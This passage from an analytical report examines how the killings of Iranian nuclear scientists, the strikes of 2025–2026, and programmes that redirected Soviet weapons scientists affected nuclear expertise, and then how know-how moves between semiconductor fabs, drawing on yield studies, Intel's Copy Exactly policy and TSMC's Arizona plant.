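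Killings can also change what a government wants to do. Iran's parliament passed a nuclear law on 1 December 2020, four days after Fakhrizadeh's death. It required the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and install more advanced centrifuges, and to reduce IAEA monitoring unless Iran got relief from sanctions. Agahi uses the law to show that the programme expanded after the killing.

Fakhrizadeh's killing was probably not the only cause. Members of parliament were already considering the bill, and their main complaint was sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the bill, but the killing seems to have made it much harder for opponents to delay.

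The centrifuge staff, whom the killing had not affected, carried out the expansion. Thirty-eight days after Fakhrizadeh died, crews at Fordow began enriching uranium to 20 per cent. So the attack may have damaged the weapons team while speeding up production of the material it would need. Since Iran had not visibly restarted its warhead work, the faster enrichment probably affected the time it would have needed to build a bomb more than the damage to the weapons team did.

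The June 2025 war seems to have strengthened support for a bomb in Iran, but the effect of the killings cannot be separated from that of the bombing. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Israel's intelligence service Mossad, said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now considered nuclear weapons a necessity, though she added that Iran would not necessarily choose to build them (Ynet, *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program*, 2026). Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* had warned after the first war that the attacks could push Iran towards a bomb.

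### Legal and moral objections

The killings of 2010 to 2020 took place outside open war, when human rights law allows a state to kill someone only to stop an imminent threat to life. A man driving to work does not pose such a threat. In war, the law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance generally treats weapons design as too indirect to count. Israel's defenders can reply that soldiers are lawful targets and that some of the eleven belonged to Iran's armed forces, as FDD reports Minouchehr did. This defence does not cover a civilian professor, and it fails if the war was unlawful. The Arms Control Association says the Israeli and American strikes had no legal basis.

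Many of the scientists also died at home, among people who had nothing to do with their work. Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, cites a local official's statement that the strike on Seddighi Saber killed nine people, injured 33 and destroyed four homes. Residents of Tehranchi's building told PBS they had not known of any link between him and the nuclear programme. Even if the killings delayed a bomb, they also harmed neighbours and children who had no say in the risk.

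### Surviving staff, ruined plants

The strikes of 2025 and 2026 left Iran with most of its centrifuge workforce, as far as anyone knows, but no known working enrichment plant. The United States had the opposite problem with Fogbank, when its new plant was ready before its staff were.

In June 2025 the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and two on the underground plant at Natanz. US and Israeli strikes also hit more than two dozen buildings at Isfahan, including those where chemists turned yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride gas and enriched gas into metal. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli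 Strikes* had already called the enrichment programme effectively destroyed, apart from leftover uranium and centrifuges.

A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, hit the weapons side harder. The IDF (2026) announced that on the first day Israel killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, and his predecessor, Reza Mozaffari-Nia. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said that Israel had killed two more nuclear scientists, but Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) does not clearly identify them. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises a report in which the Institute counted at least six destroyed sites with confirmed nuclear links.

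The strikes also hit the universities that had employed the weapons scientists. One badly damaged the laser institute at Shahid Beheshti University. Officials there said its scientific work continued, according to Press TV's *Shahid Beheshti University’s laser institute continues scientific work despite US-Israeli strike* (2026). State television has a strong incentive to report this, but researchers could probably do some of their work in other rooms.

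Centrifuge makers cannot work without their machines. After the sabotage at Karaj in 2021, experienced makers were producing parts again in two months. But Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran's above-ground centrifuge factories were still in ruins, with no clear sign of rebuilding. By then, the makers had had nearly fourteen months to restart production.

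The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in late October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged nuclear facilities since June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). CNN had reported in July that satellite images showed repairs at Parchin, a military site once used for explosives tests, and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, which summarised CNN's report, said there was no sign of restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, which agrees with Grossi's account of the main enrichment sites.

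Lack of skill probably did not cause the delay, since Iran's makers and operators had built and run thousands of advanced machines just before the war. The loss of their workshops and the fear of new strikes are better explanations. Anyone who rebuilt a known plant would be under constant surveillance and could expect it to be bombed again. The government may also have decided to wait. The case therefore shows that a retained workforce does not guarantee a quick restart after heavy damage, but it does not show how fast these people could work if left alone.

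### How long rebuilding would take

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differed widely from the start. In June 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years". James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute thought Iran could still build a weapon within a year, using surviving centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, which reports the last two views, says such a fast route is possible but a lot would have to go right.

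The 2026 estimates have not converged. Some of them measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | US intelligence | Time to build a bomb | About 9 to 12 months |
| May | Institute for Science and International Security | Chance of completing a working bomb within one to two years | Low |
| June | David Albright | Time to attempt a bomb | At least a year, success uncertain |
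| August | James Acton | Time to build a bomb | Less than a year, perhaps much less |
| August | Arms Control Association | Time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, given access to the stock and about 100 advanced centrifuges | Weeks |
| November | Ephraim Asculai | Delay caused by the military damage | Perhaps no more than two or three years |

Before June 2025, US intelligence estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. The estimate then rose to nine months to a year and, according to the Miami Herald report, did not change after two months of the second war. American strikes in that war had focused on conventional forces, and Iran still had its uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security disputes the unchanged estimate, arguing that it does not fit the visible destruction of weapons sites.

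This disagreement is partly about people. The Institute gives a lot of weight to the scientists who died and the laboratories they used, so it expects an Iranian bomb to fail or arrive late. Albright repeated this in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) and said that only "remnants" of the centrifuge programme were left. In Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years, said that Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge". Neither man can have counted the surviving experts. Albright's view is more persuasive for warheads and Asculai's for enrichment, because the killings affected the two fields differently.

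For the enrichment step, uranium and machines matter more than the number of staff. Before the first war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The hundred centrifuges in the Arms Control Association's estimate are fewer than one full cascade and less than half a per cent of the 22,000 that Iran had. A small crew could run them, so an attacker trying to prevent this by killing people would have to find nearly everyone with the right experience.

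Iran would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal, and the strikes probably destroyed the plant at Isfahan that could do this. The surviving weapons scientists would then have to build the bomb, and the loss of the eleven scientists would cause the most delay at this stage.

### What inspectors cannot see

The IAEA has not returned to any of the bombed sites since June 2025 and has inspected only the Bushehr power station since then, most recently in September 2026. The Associated Press reports that Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks. At the IAEA board meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

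The agency cannot confirm where the enriched uranium is. Analysts cited by Ynet think well over half of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent may be buried at Isfahan, with the rest at Fordow and Natanz. The uranium is stored as a gas in cylinders about the size of a diver's tank, which staff could move without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels.

Inspectors have also never entered an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and said was at Isfahan. They had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the war began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

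The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* pointed out in November 2025 that the agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran had built but never installed. If there were a few hundred and they survived, Iran could start a small plant without making new rotors, and it would need people who can operate centrifuges more than people who can make them.

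The workforce is harder still to observe. Satellite images can show a new tunnel entrance, but not whether the AEOI still pays its rotor makers, whether the crews from Natanz and Fordow have stayed together, or how many workers have found other jobs. Before the war, inspectors met some of the operators on their visits, but they no longer do. The rotor makers' skills may also be fading after more than a year without their usual workshops.

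## Giving weapons scientists civilian work

As far as anyone knows, most of Iran's nuclear specialists survived the sanctions and killings and are still in the country. Agahi points to a different way of dealing with such people. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and its allies paid weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries, so that poverty would not push them into selling what they knew. Moving weapons experts into civilian work, usually with outside funding, is called redirection.

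*Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) describes the suicide in October 1996 of Vladimir Nechai, the director of a leading Russian nuclear weapons institute. His staff had not been paid for five months, and their salaries averaged only about $30 a month when they did arrive. Science centre officials, cited in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists were working in the Soviet Union when it collapsed. Western governments feared that some would go to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

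### The Center in Moscow

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Russia's parliament refused to consider the agreement, and the Center could not begin work until March 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv funded its first projects in 1995.

A proposal for American money went through five stages:

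1. The scientists sent it through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify who on the team had weapons experience.
2. The Center checked the proposal and passed it to the funding governments.
3. American scientists judged its merit. US officials generally rejected a project if fewer than half of its scientists were senior weapons experts.
4. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for military uses and for links to countries such as Iran. They turned down a rocket designed to launch several satellites because it could also have launched several warheads.
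5. The Center's governing board made the final decision.

Each government had a veto at the first stage. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the Americans could not reach their scientists. Money was also short. Before the board meeting of March 2001, US officials reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

The Center paid scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Their institutes received at most 10 per cent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating. The average project cost about $320,000 over 30 months, according to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998).

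The Center's staff, most of them Russian, visited each project at least once. They interviewed scientists in private and compared timesheets with the accounts. The US Defense Department carried out 84 further audits in 1999 and 2000. Most of the problems found were minor. Officials in Kyiv said their most serious case was a scientist who had charged for time he spent in hospital.

But auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, and they could check only the work the Center paid for. Of the about 6,500 senior scientists who worked on US-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters did so for 100 days or fewer, nearly half for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 for 200 days or more. The agreements did not stop Russian scientists from spending the rest of the year on nuclear weapons at their own institutes.

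By early 2001, the two centres had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, and funders had put $328.5 million into their projects. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reports that by 2010 or 2011 the Moscow Center alone had supported more than 2,700 projects and about 76,000 scientists, with $850 million in grants. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives much higher sums, including about $1.5 billion for Russia up to 2015. The few extra years of projects cannot explain the difference, so ISTC's figure probably includes spending that the $850 million left out. The headcounts can also mislead, because they count someone who worked on a project for a few days the same as someone who worked on it for years.

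### Would they work for Iran or North Korea?

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether the grants made scientists less willing to work for states of concern. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. One in five said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among those without, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave on the results.

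The gap is large, but grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who apply for Western money may already prefer to work with the West. Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would partly correct for this, but the 25 per cent figure combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. Rejected applicants made up only 12 per cent of the sample, or roughly 70 people. Grant recipients also had a reason to give the answer their funders wanted, and the State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey.

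Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, which suggests that the Western grants had some effect. Both groups had won research money, so the ability to win it does not by itself explain the difference.

The survey has little data on the people who designed and built nuclear warheads, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes. Among the scientists they reached, those with weapons experience were no more or less willing to move than the others. Scientists who would consider moving may also never do so. But at least one Soviet weapons expert, Vyacheslav Danilenko, did work in Iran while the Center was running.

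### Who received the money

The US Energy Department ran a similar programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which sent some of its payments through the Center. It was meant to support weapons scientists at first and then find them permanent jobs in private companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the department had exaggerated the programme's success at both.

GAO examined the payment records of 97 projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54 per cent had not claimed any weapons experience, and they received about $10 million of the $25 million in payments. Some of them may have had experience they did not disclose. Some American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask about it, and that participants on one project had been told not to discuss their weapons work. But GAO also visited an institute that its American project manager believed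 had worked on biological weapons. The Russian project leader said it never had, and the Energy Department cancelled the project.

The Energy Department said it had helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs, but it had not checked the numbers that companies and institutes reported. Nearly a third of the jobs were part-time. One institute reported 350 jobs, but its officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. A project on thorium fuel for reactors supposedly created 510 jobs, but more than 400 of those depended on a separate department contract, and by the time of the audit at most 12 people were still doing related work.

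Weiner, who studied four American programmes, reached a similar conclusion. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008. Its short-term contracts supported scientists through the worst years, and some institutes would not have survived without them. But few attempts to create permanent jobs or convert institutes to civilian work succeeded. Weiner mainly blames the American departments, which designed their programmes and measured success to suit their own needs.

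Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes GAO interviewed said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. About 15 per cent of the people in the payment records were born in 1970 or later, too late to have done much for the Soviet weapons programmes. John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists, according to Bellona (2008). GAO did not show that these younger people worked on weapons, but their institutes were free to assign them to such work.

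### Spread and restart

Weapons expertise poses two dangers. Experts can spread it to another country by moving there, training its students or selling advice, and their own state can use them to restart a programme it has stopped. A civilian salary gives scientists less reason to sell their knowledge abroad. But if they earn it at their old institute, it also helps to keep the team together and in practice, which makes a restart easier.

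The table gives the likely effects of four arrangements, based on how skills fade and teams break up.

| What happens to the staff | Danger of spread | Danger of restart |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time civilian grants at the old institute | Lower | Stays high, because the team remains together |
| Full-time civilian nuclear work at another site | Lower | Falls slowly, because some skills stay in use |
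| Full-time work in unrelated fields | Lower while the pay is good | Falls as skills fade and people lose touch |
| Dismissal without support | Higher | Falls if the team scatters |

Most of the grants for former Soviet scientists belong in the first row. American officials reviewing proposals for the Center considered the risk that the money would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut back its research. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought the Center's support for such institutes had probably undone whatever good it did, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*. Matthew Bunn of Harvard University said that in the 1990s the Center had been a lifeline for people who might otherwise have been desperate enough to sell their services.

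Bunn's and Sokolski's views are compatible, since Bunn was talking about the spread of weapons know-how and Sokolski about the institutes' capacity for weapons work. Giving priority to preventing spread was reasonable in Russia's case. Russia was a recognised nuclear power and had not agreed to close its weapons programme, so it broke no promise by keeping its designers. The same grants would be much riskier in a country that had agreed to stop, because they could shorten the time it needed to restart.

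The focus on senior scientists also suited the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, because one experienced designer could save a foreign programme years of mistakes. But a restart also needs machinists, technicians and maintenance crews. Some institute directors told GAO that about half of their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, most of them junior scientists, technicians and support workers. An institute could therefore keep its leading designers and still lose many of the people who built what they designed.

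Even the spread of knowledge is hard to prevent with salaries alone, because scientists can pass it on without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) call this "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government cited national security when it closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. Institutes can sell expertise too. Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some of the facilities in the Energy Department's programme also supplied technology and expertise for Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. This was civilian work that Moscow had approved, and a grant to an individual scientist could not have stopped it.

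### Russia leaves the Center

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010. By then its economy had recovered, and Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, told an interviewer that "the mission has been accomplished". Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed in 2007 had already said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of their scientists moving to countries of concern. They worried more about losing people to the United States and western Europe.

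WMD Junction adds that Russian security agencies suspected the Center of exposing the country to espionage. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that coordinated Russia's part in the programme, was by then also competing with the donor countries' nuclear firms.

Russia allowed already funded projects to finish. In April 2011 the Center was winding down 355 of them, worth about $155 million. According to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, the Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the headquarters moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The Center now works in many countries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but on a much smaller scale. The ISTC reports that in 2016 it paid about $3.5 million in grants, which benefited 1,129 scientists. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026)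 reports that on 7 January President Donald Trump's administration ordered the United States to withdraw from the sister centre in Kyiv.

When the Moscow office closed, foreign governments lost its site visits and private interviews with Russian weapons scientists. Russia kept the institutes, where foreign grants had helped scientists stay in their jobs. It had already begun a $700 billion modernisation of its armed forces, including its nuclear forces, and could use those scientists.

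### The offer to Yongbyon

In February 2008, while North Korean workers were disabling the plants at Yongbyon, an American delegation tried to interest their managers in moving staff to civilian work. *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists three ideas. The staff could decontaminate and dismantle the old facilities, which would occupy a large share of them for a time. They could work with Americans on radiation safety and environmental clean-up. They could also use the site's small Soviet-built research reactor, the IRT-2000, to make radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry.

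The third idea was technically possible. Yongbyon's officials said that the reactor could run for several more decades with minor improvements, and that the staff had made isotopes before. But the reactor had received no new fuel since the Soviet Union collapsed. Its most recent fuel was uranium enriched to 36 and 80 per cent, which Hecker said nobody would supply because of the weapons risk. The officials thought they could convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel.

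Ri Hong Sop, the site's former director, wanted his engineers to work on light-water reactors, though they had no experience with that type and would have to retrain. He also asked how to keep a scientific base for the future. Hecker asked what the staff could do outside the nuclear field, but warned that such moves had been difficult in the United States and Russia.

These proposals would have affected a restart in different ways. Dismantling the old plants would have kept the staff together while they destroyed the equipment they knew how to run. Isotope production would have kept some staff practised in operating a reactor and separating radioactive materials, skills that overlap with those needed for plutonium production. Ri's plan would have preserved a large team of nuclear engineers, though they would have worked on an unfamiliar machine.

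None of this went beyond discussion. The foreign ministry refused to discuss new jobs until the facilities had been dismantled, and it did not let Hecker visit the research reactor. The talks on disablement had already stalled. *North Korea Trip Report* (Luse, 2008), a memo by a US Senate aide who travelled with Hecker, records that North Korea had missed its deadline of 31 December 2007 for declaring all its nuclear programmes. Its officials complained that only 200,000 of the promised million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid had arrived, and that the United States still listed their country as a sponsor of terrorism. Luse found that the deliveries were late. Washington wanted the declaration before it took North Korea off the list, and North Korea slowed the disablement while it waited. In autumn 2008 North Korea began to reverse the work, so it never reached dismantlement, the stage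 at which it had promised to discuss jobs.

The order of events also suited North Korea's government. Hecker thought its leaders had decided to end plutonium production if the other countries kept their promises, but had kept the ability to restart it in case those countries did not. Moving the operators to other work before dismantlement would have weakened that ability.

The Soviet model fitted North Korea poorly. The fear in Russia was that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge against their government's wishes. Yongbyon's specialists still worked for the state, and Hecker suspected that the state itself had helped Syria build a reactor. Paying individuals better would not have prevented such help. Two years later, North Korea gave some of its engineers the work Ri had wanted, on a light-water reactor of its own design, while keeping the old reactor on standby.

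## What chip-plant engineers know and how it moves between firms

Chip engineers change employers far more freely than nuclear weapons scientists do, and their companies constantly measure the results of their work. The chip industry therefore offers better evidence than the nuclear programmes on what experienced people add to a plant and how much of their knowledge they can take to another.

### A fab and its recipe

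A fab makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a film and a light-sensitive layer called photoresist, then project a circuit pattern onto it (lithography). Other machines etch the pattern into the film, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity, and clean the surface. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to build up transistors and wiring layer by layer, then tests the chips and cuts the wafer apart. In the mid-1990s, this process took more than a hundred main steps (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, 1996). The most advanced chips now take more than 2,000 (Chiang, *TSMC Arizona yields depend on Taiwan's on-site experts*).

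The recipe is the set of temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times for all these steps. It is explicit knowledge, and a company can send it to another plant in seconds. But Appleyard and colleagues found that the development of many steps depended on "art and know-how rather than science", and that engineers could not easily reproduce those steps on different machines or in a different building.

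### What the recipe leaves out

Equipment engineers know how their machines drift. A plasma etcher, which removes material with an electrically charged gas, gradually becomes coated with residue on its chamber walls. As the residue builds up, the etcher removes slightly more or less material at the same settings. Cleaning the chamber changes its behaviour again, often for the first few wafers. Sensors record much of this, and software corrects some of it. But an engineer who has looked after a machine for years may know which of two supposedly identical chambers drifts sooner, or whether an odd reading means a worn part or a bad sensor.

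Process engineers have to know how the steps affect each other. A film can be within its permitted thickness and still cause trouble twenty steps later, when an etch fails to cut all the way through it. As circuits shrank, the results began to depend on conditions engineers had once ignored, such as air pressure and rinse-water temperature. Fabs group related steps into modules, such as etching or lithography. A manager told Appleyard and colleagues, "Every new module will have at least one major problem to solve."

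When the share of working chips drops suddenly, yield engineers trace the cause, starting with where the bad chips lie on the wafers. A curved scratch suggests a polishing machine or a robot arm, while a ring of failures near the edge suggests an uneven film. The engineers then search the wafers' processing histories for a machine that handled most of the bad ones. If one stands out, the fab can send half of a batch through it and half through another machine, then compare the results. With thousands of steps to search, some machine that didn't cause the defects will nearly always match the pattern by chance, so engineers need experience to judge which matches are worth testing.

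Such tests can mislead, because yields vary from wafer to wafer even when nobody changes anything. Roger Bohn's *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995) measured this variation, or noise, in yield data from five plants, then simulated the same controlled experiment in each to see how often it would give the wrong answer. Noise was high in all but the best plants. A stable plant can therefore learn faster, which gives an experienced crew a further advantage. A fab that had just restarted would probably be noisy, and its engineers would have to reduce the noise before they could trust their experiments.

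### The arithmetic of yield

If defects land at random and a single one ruins a chip, then

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield (the share of chips that work), A is the area of a chip and D is the defect density, the number of defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of defects on a chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none.

A wafer might hold 60 chips of 8 cm² each, about the size of a large AI processor. At 0.5 defects per cm², the average chip has four defects and about 1 of the 60 works. At 0.1 defects per cm², the average falls to 0.8 defects and about 27 chips work. The last column of the table gives the yield of a much smaller chip at the same defect densities.

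| Defects per cm² | Yield of 8 cm² chips | Working chips out of 60 | Yield of 1 cm² chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27 | 90% |

The fab pays for the whole wafer no matter how many of its chips work. Reducing the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore cuts the cost of each working large chip to about a twenty-fifth of what it was, but it cuts the cost of a small one by only about a third. So skill at removing defects matters most to companies that make large chips, such as AI processors.

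In real fabs, defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than this formula predicts, and designers add spare circuits so that a chip can survive some damage. Besides stray particles, failures can come from a step that falls outside its physical limits, for instance by leaving a film too thin. Appleyard and colleagues say that such errors are a more serious problem in new processes, which engineers do not yet understand well.

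They also estimated what poor yields cost the makers of one generation of memory chip, using yield data from eight manufacturing processes and assuming that each wafer cost $1,000. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yields. Another process had such low yields at first that its extra cost reached $1,466 per chip. The gaps narrowed but had not closed after three years. Differences in chip design and equipment probably explain part of them, so they don't reflect the engineers' skill alone.

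### Learning in fabs

Nile Hatch and David Mowery, in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), found that fabs improved through deliberate work to raise yield, not through output alone. Most earlier studies of the learning curve, the fall in unit costs as a factory gains experience, had treated it as a by-product of making more units. Appleyard and colleagues summarise an earlier version of Hatch and Mowery's analysis, which found that defect densities fell faster when managers assigned more engineering time to experiments and problem-solving. To recover its old yields, a restarted fab would therefore need engineers to find out why chips were failing, as well as time running wafers.

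Those engineers are scarce even within a successful company. Hatch and Mowery found that when a fab introduced a new process, the engineers who debugged it had less time for existing processes, which then improved more slowly.

Fabs that began a new process with many defects struggled to catch up with those that began with few, particularly in the most advanced processes. Appleyard and colleagues explain that know-how takes time to reach competitors through job changes and technical journals.

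According to Hatch and Mowery, part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they developed it, so a company loses that part even when it moves the process to one of its own production fabs. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had a dedicated development plant, placed it near the production fab and gave both the same equipment.

These results are correlations from the 1990s, and a well-managed company may have both matching equipment and better engineers. Differences between firms also remained after the researchers accounted for the practices they could measure. The studies are good evidence that engineering effort speeds learning, but they did not measure what happens when a fab loses its experienced engineers.

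### Problem solvers who travel

Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calls information "sticky" if it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, found that when only one site has the sticky information needed to solve a problem, people tend to work on it there.

In a fab, the needed information is often split between the chipmaker, which knows its process, and the toolmaker, which knows the machine. Weber and Von Hippel (2001), in *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability*, studied how the two sides work together. They interviewed 37 industry experts one to one and collected 69 cases of solved problems with yields, processes and equipment from the last quarter of the twentieth century. From these cases they drew a random sample of 398 points at which a company using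 a technology and its supplier worked together or could have, covering 35 users and 23 suppliers. In nearly all the cases the problem belonged to the chipmaker, which decided who would work on it and where.

Weber (2002) concluded that slow transfer of knowledge was limiting chipmakers' profits. A stopped or faulty production line lost money so quickly that nobody could wait for one side to teach the other, so the problem solvers travelled to the other company's site. This kept losses down but created a shortage of experts. The study included only solved problems and relied on the experts' own accounts, so it may have missed cases where the right person never arrived.

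The shortage helps explain why toolmakers keep so many people inside their customers' fabs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has about 10,000 customer-support engineers in fabs around the world. The engineers work twelve-hour shifts, day and night. New ones train for nearly a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before ASML lets them work on a machine alone. One engineer noticed by touch that a cooling hose was very slightly warped, a fault that would have stopped the machine at once if the hose had burst.

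So a chipmaker could keep all its own employees and still lack knowledge it needs to run the plant. The field engineers work for another company, often a foreign one, which can withdraw them. The machines also need that company's spare parts and software updates.

### Copying a whole factory

Intel tried to reduce the loss of knowledge between plants with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new fab duplicates the one where the company developed the process. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalled that many of his engineers disliked the policy because they wanted to adjust their own plants. They asked whether they could vote on it, and he made clear that he would overrule them.

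China Daily (2006) reported that Intel copied even the colour of the workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent light. Its engineers often didn't know which details mattered, so they copied everything they could. This let the company move a process without fully understanding it.

Engineers compared the new fab with the original at four levels:

1. They measured what went into each machine, such as gases, pressures and temperatures.
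2. They measured what came out of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They tested small electrical structures printed on the wafer.
4. They tested the finished chips.

If a value did not match, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by changing another setting, because that might upset a later step. In one case a subtle fault appeared in a chip's metal wiring. Because the two plants were almost identical, the engineers had few differences to check, and within a week they had traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe.

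Before Copy Exactly, Intel needed about a year to bring a new factory's yields up to the original plant's. By the late 1990s, it expected a new factory to match those yields from the first wafers. Hatch and Mowery's finding about identical equipment supports the idea behind the policy. A later Intel document, *Manufacturing Capital*, describes the same practice of transferring new processes identically from a central development fab.

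Even so, Intel moved people as well as machines and documents. China Daily reported that employees from around the world spent more than a year at a laboratory in Oregon, each learning a small part of the new recipe to take back to their own plant.

Appleyard and colleagues found a similar practice at a company they call Multiplex Electronics, which brought production staff to its development site for six months to a year. It also gave the receiving plant a thick binder of specifications, with a section on patterns of failure and what they meant. Another company, which they call Supreme Technologies, sent fewer people for shorter visits, and its new process was about a year late. But that process was also unusually ambitious, since about 90 per cent of its steps were new, and the company chose the receiving fab less than six months before the transfer began. The comparison therefore cannot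 show how much of the delay longer visits would have prevented.

To copy a process exactly, engineers need a one that is still running to copy from. Multiplex Electronics kept each process running at the development site for at least a year after the transfer, so that engineers at the new plant could compare their results with the original's. If a company had stopped all its fabs, its engineers would have only records for comparison. A rival that hires a few engineers cannot copy exactly either, because it has no access to the original plant and may be unable to buy the same machines.

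### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has recently had to move its know-how from Taiwan to Arizona. In July 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and said it was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan. In January 2026, with the fab in production, Chiang reported that its yields depended on experts from Taiwan working on site.

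TSMC owned the recipe and could order the same machines it used at home, and neither trade secrets nor export controls blocked transfers between its two sites. It sent people anyway, which suggests that the recipe and machines were not enough to get good yields quickly. But TSMC has not run the fab without its Taiwanese staff, so nobody knows how far yields would fall or how soon American engineers could restore them. The early installation problems may also have come more from a lack of construction skills than from a lack of process knowledge.

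### Liang Mong-song and the engineers who followed him

Liang Mong-song is the best-known example of know-how moving to a competitor. He had helped lead research at TSMC and then worked for its Korean rival Samsung. In October 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. About two years later, SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips, and it went on to make 7-nanometre ones. (The industry labels each generation of process in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.)

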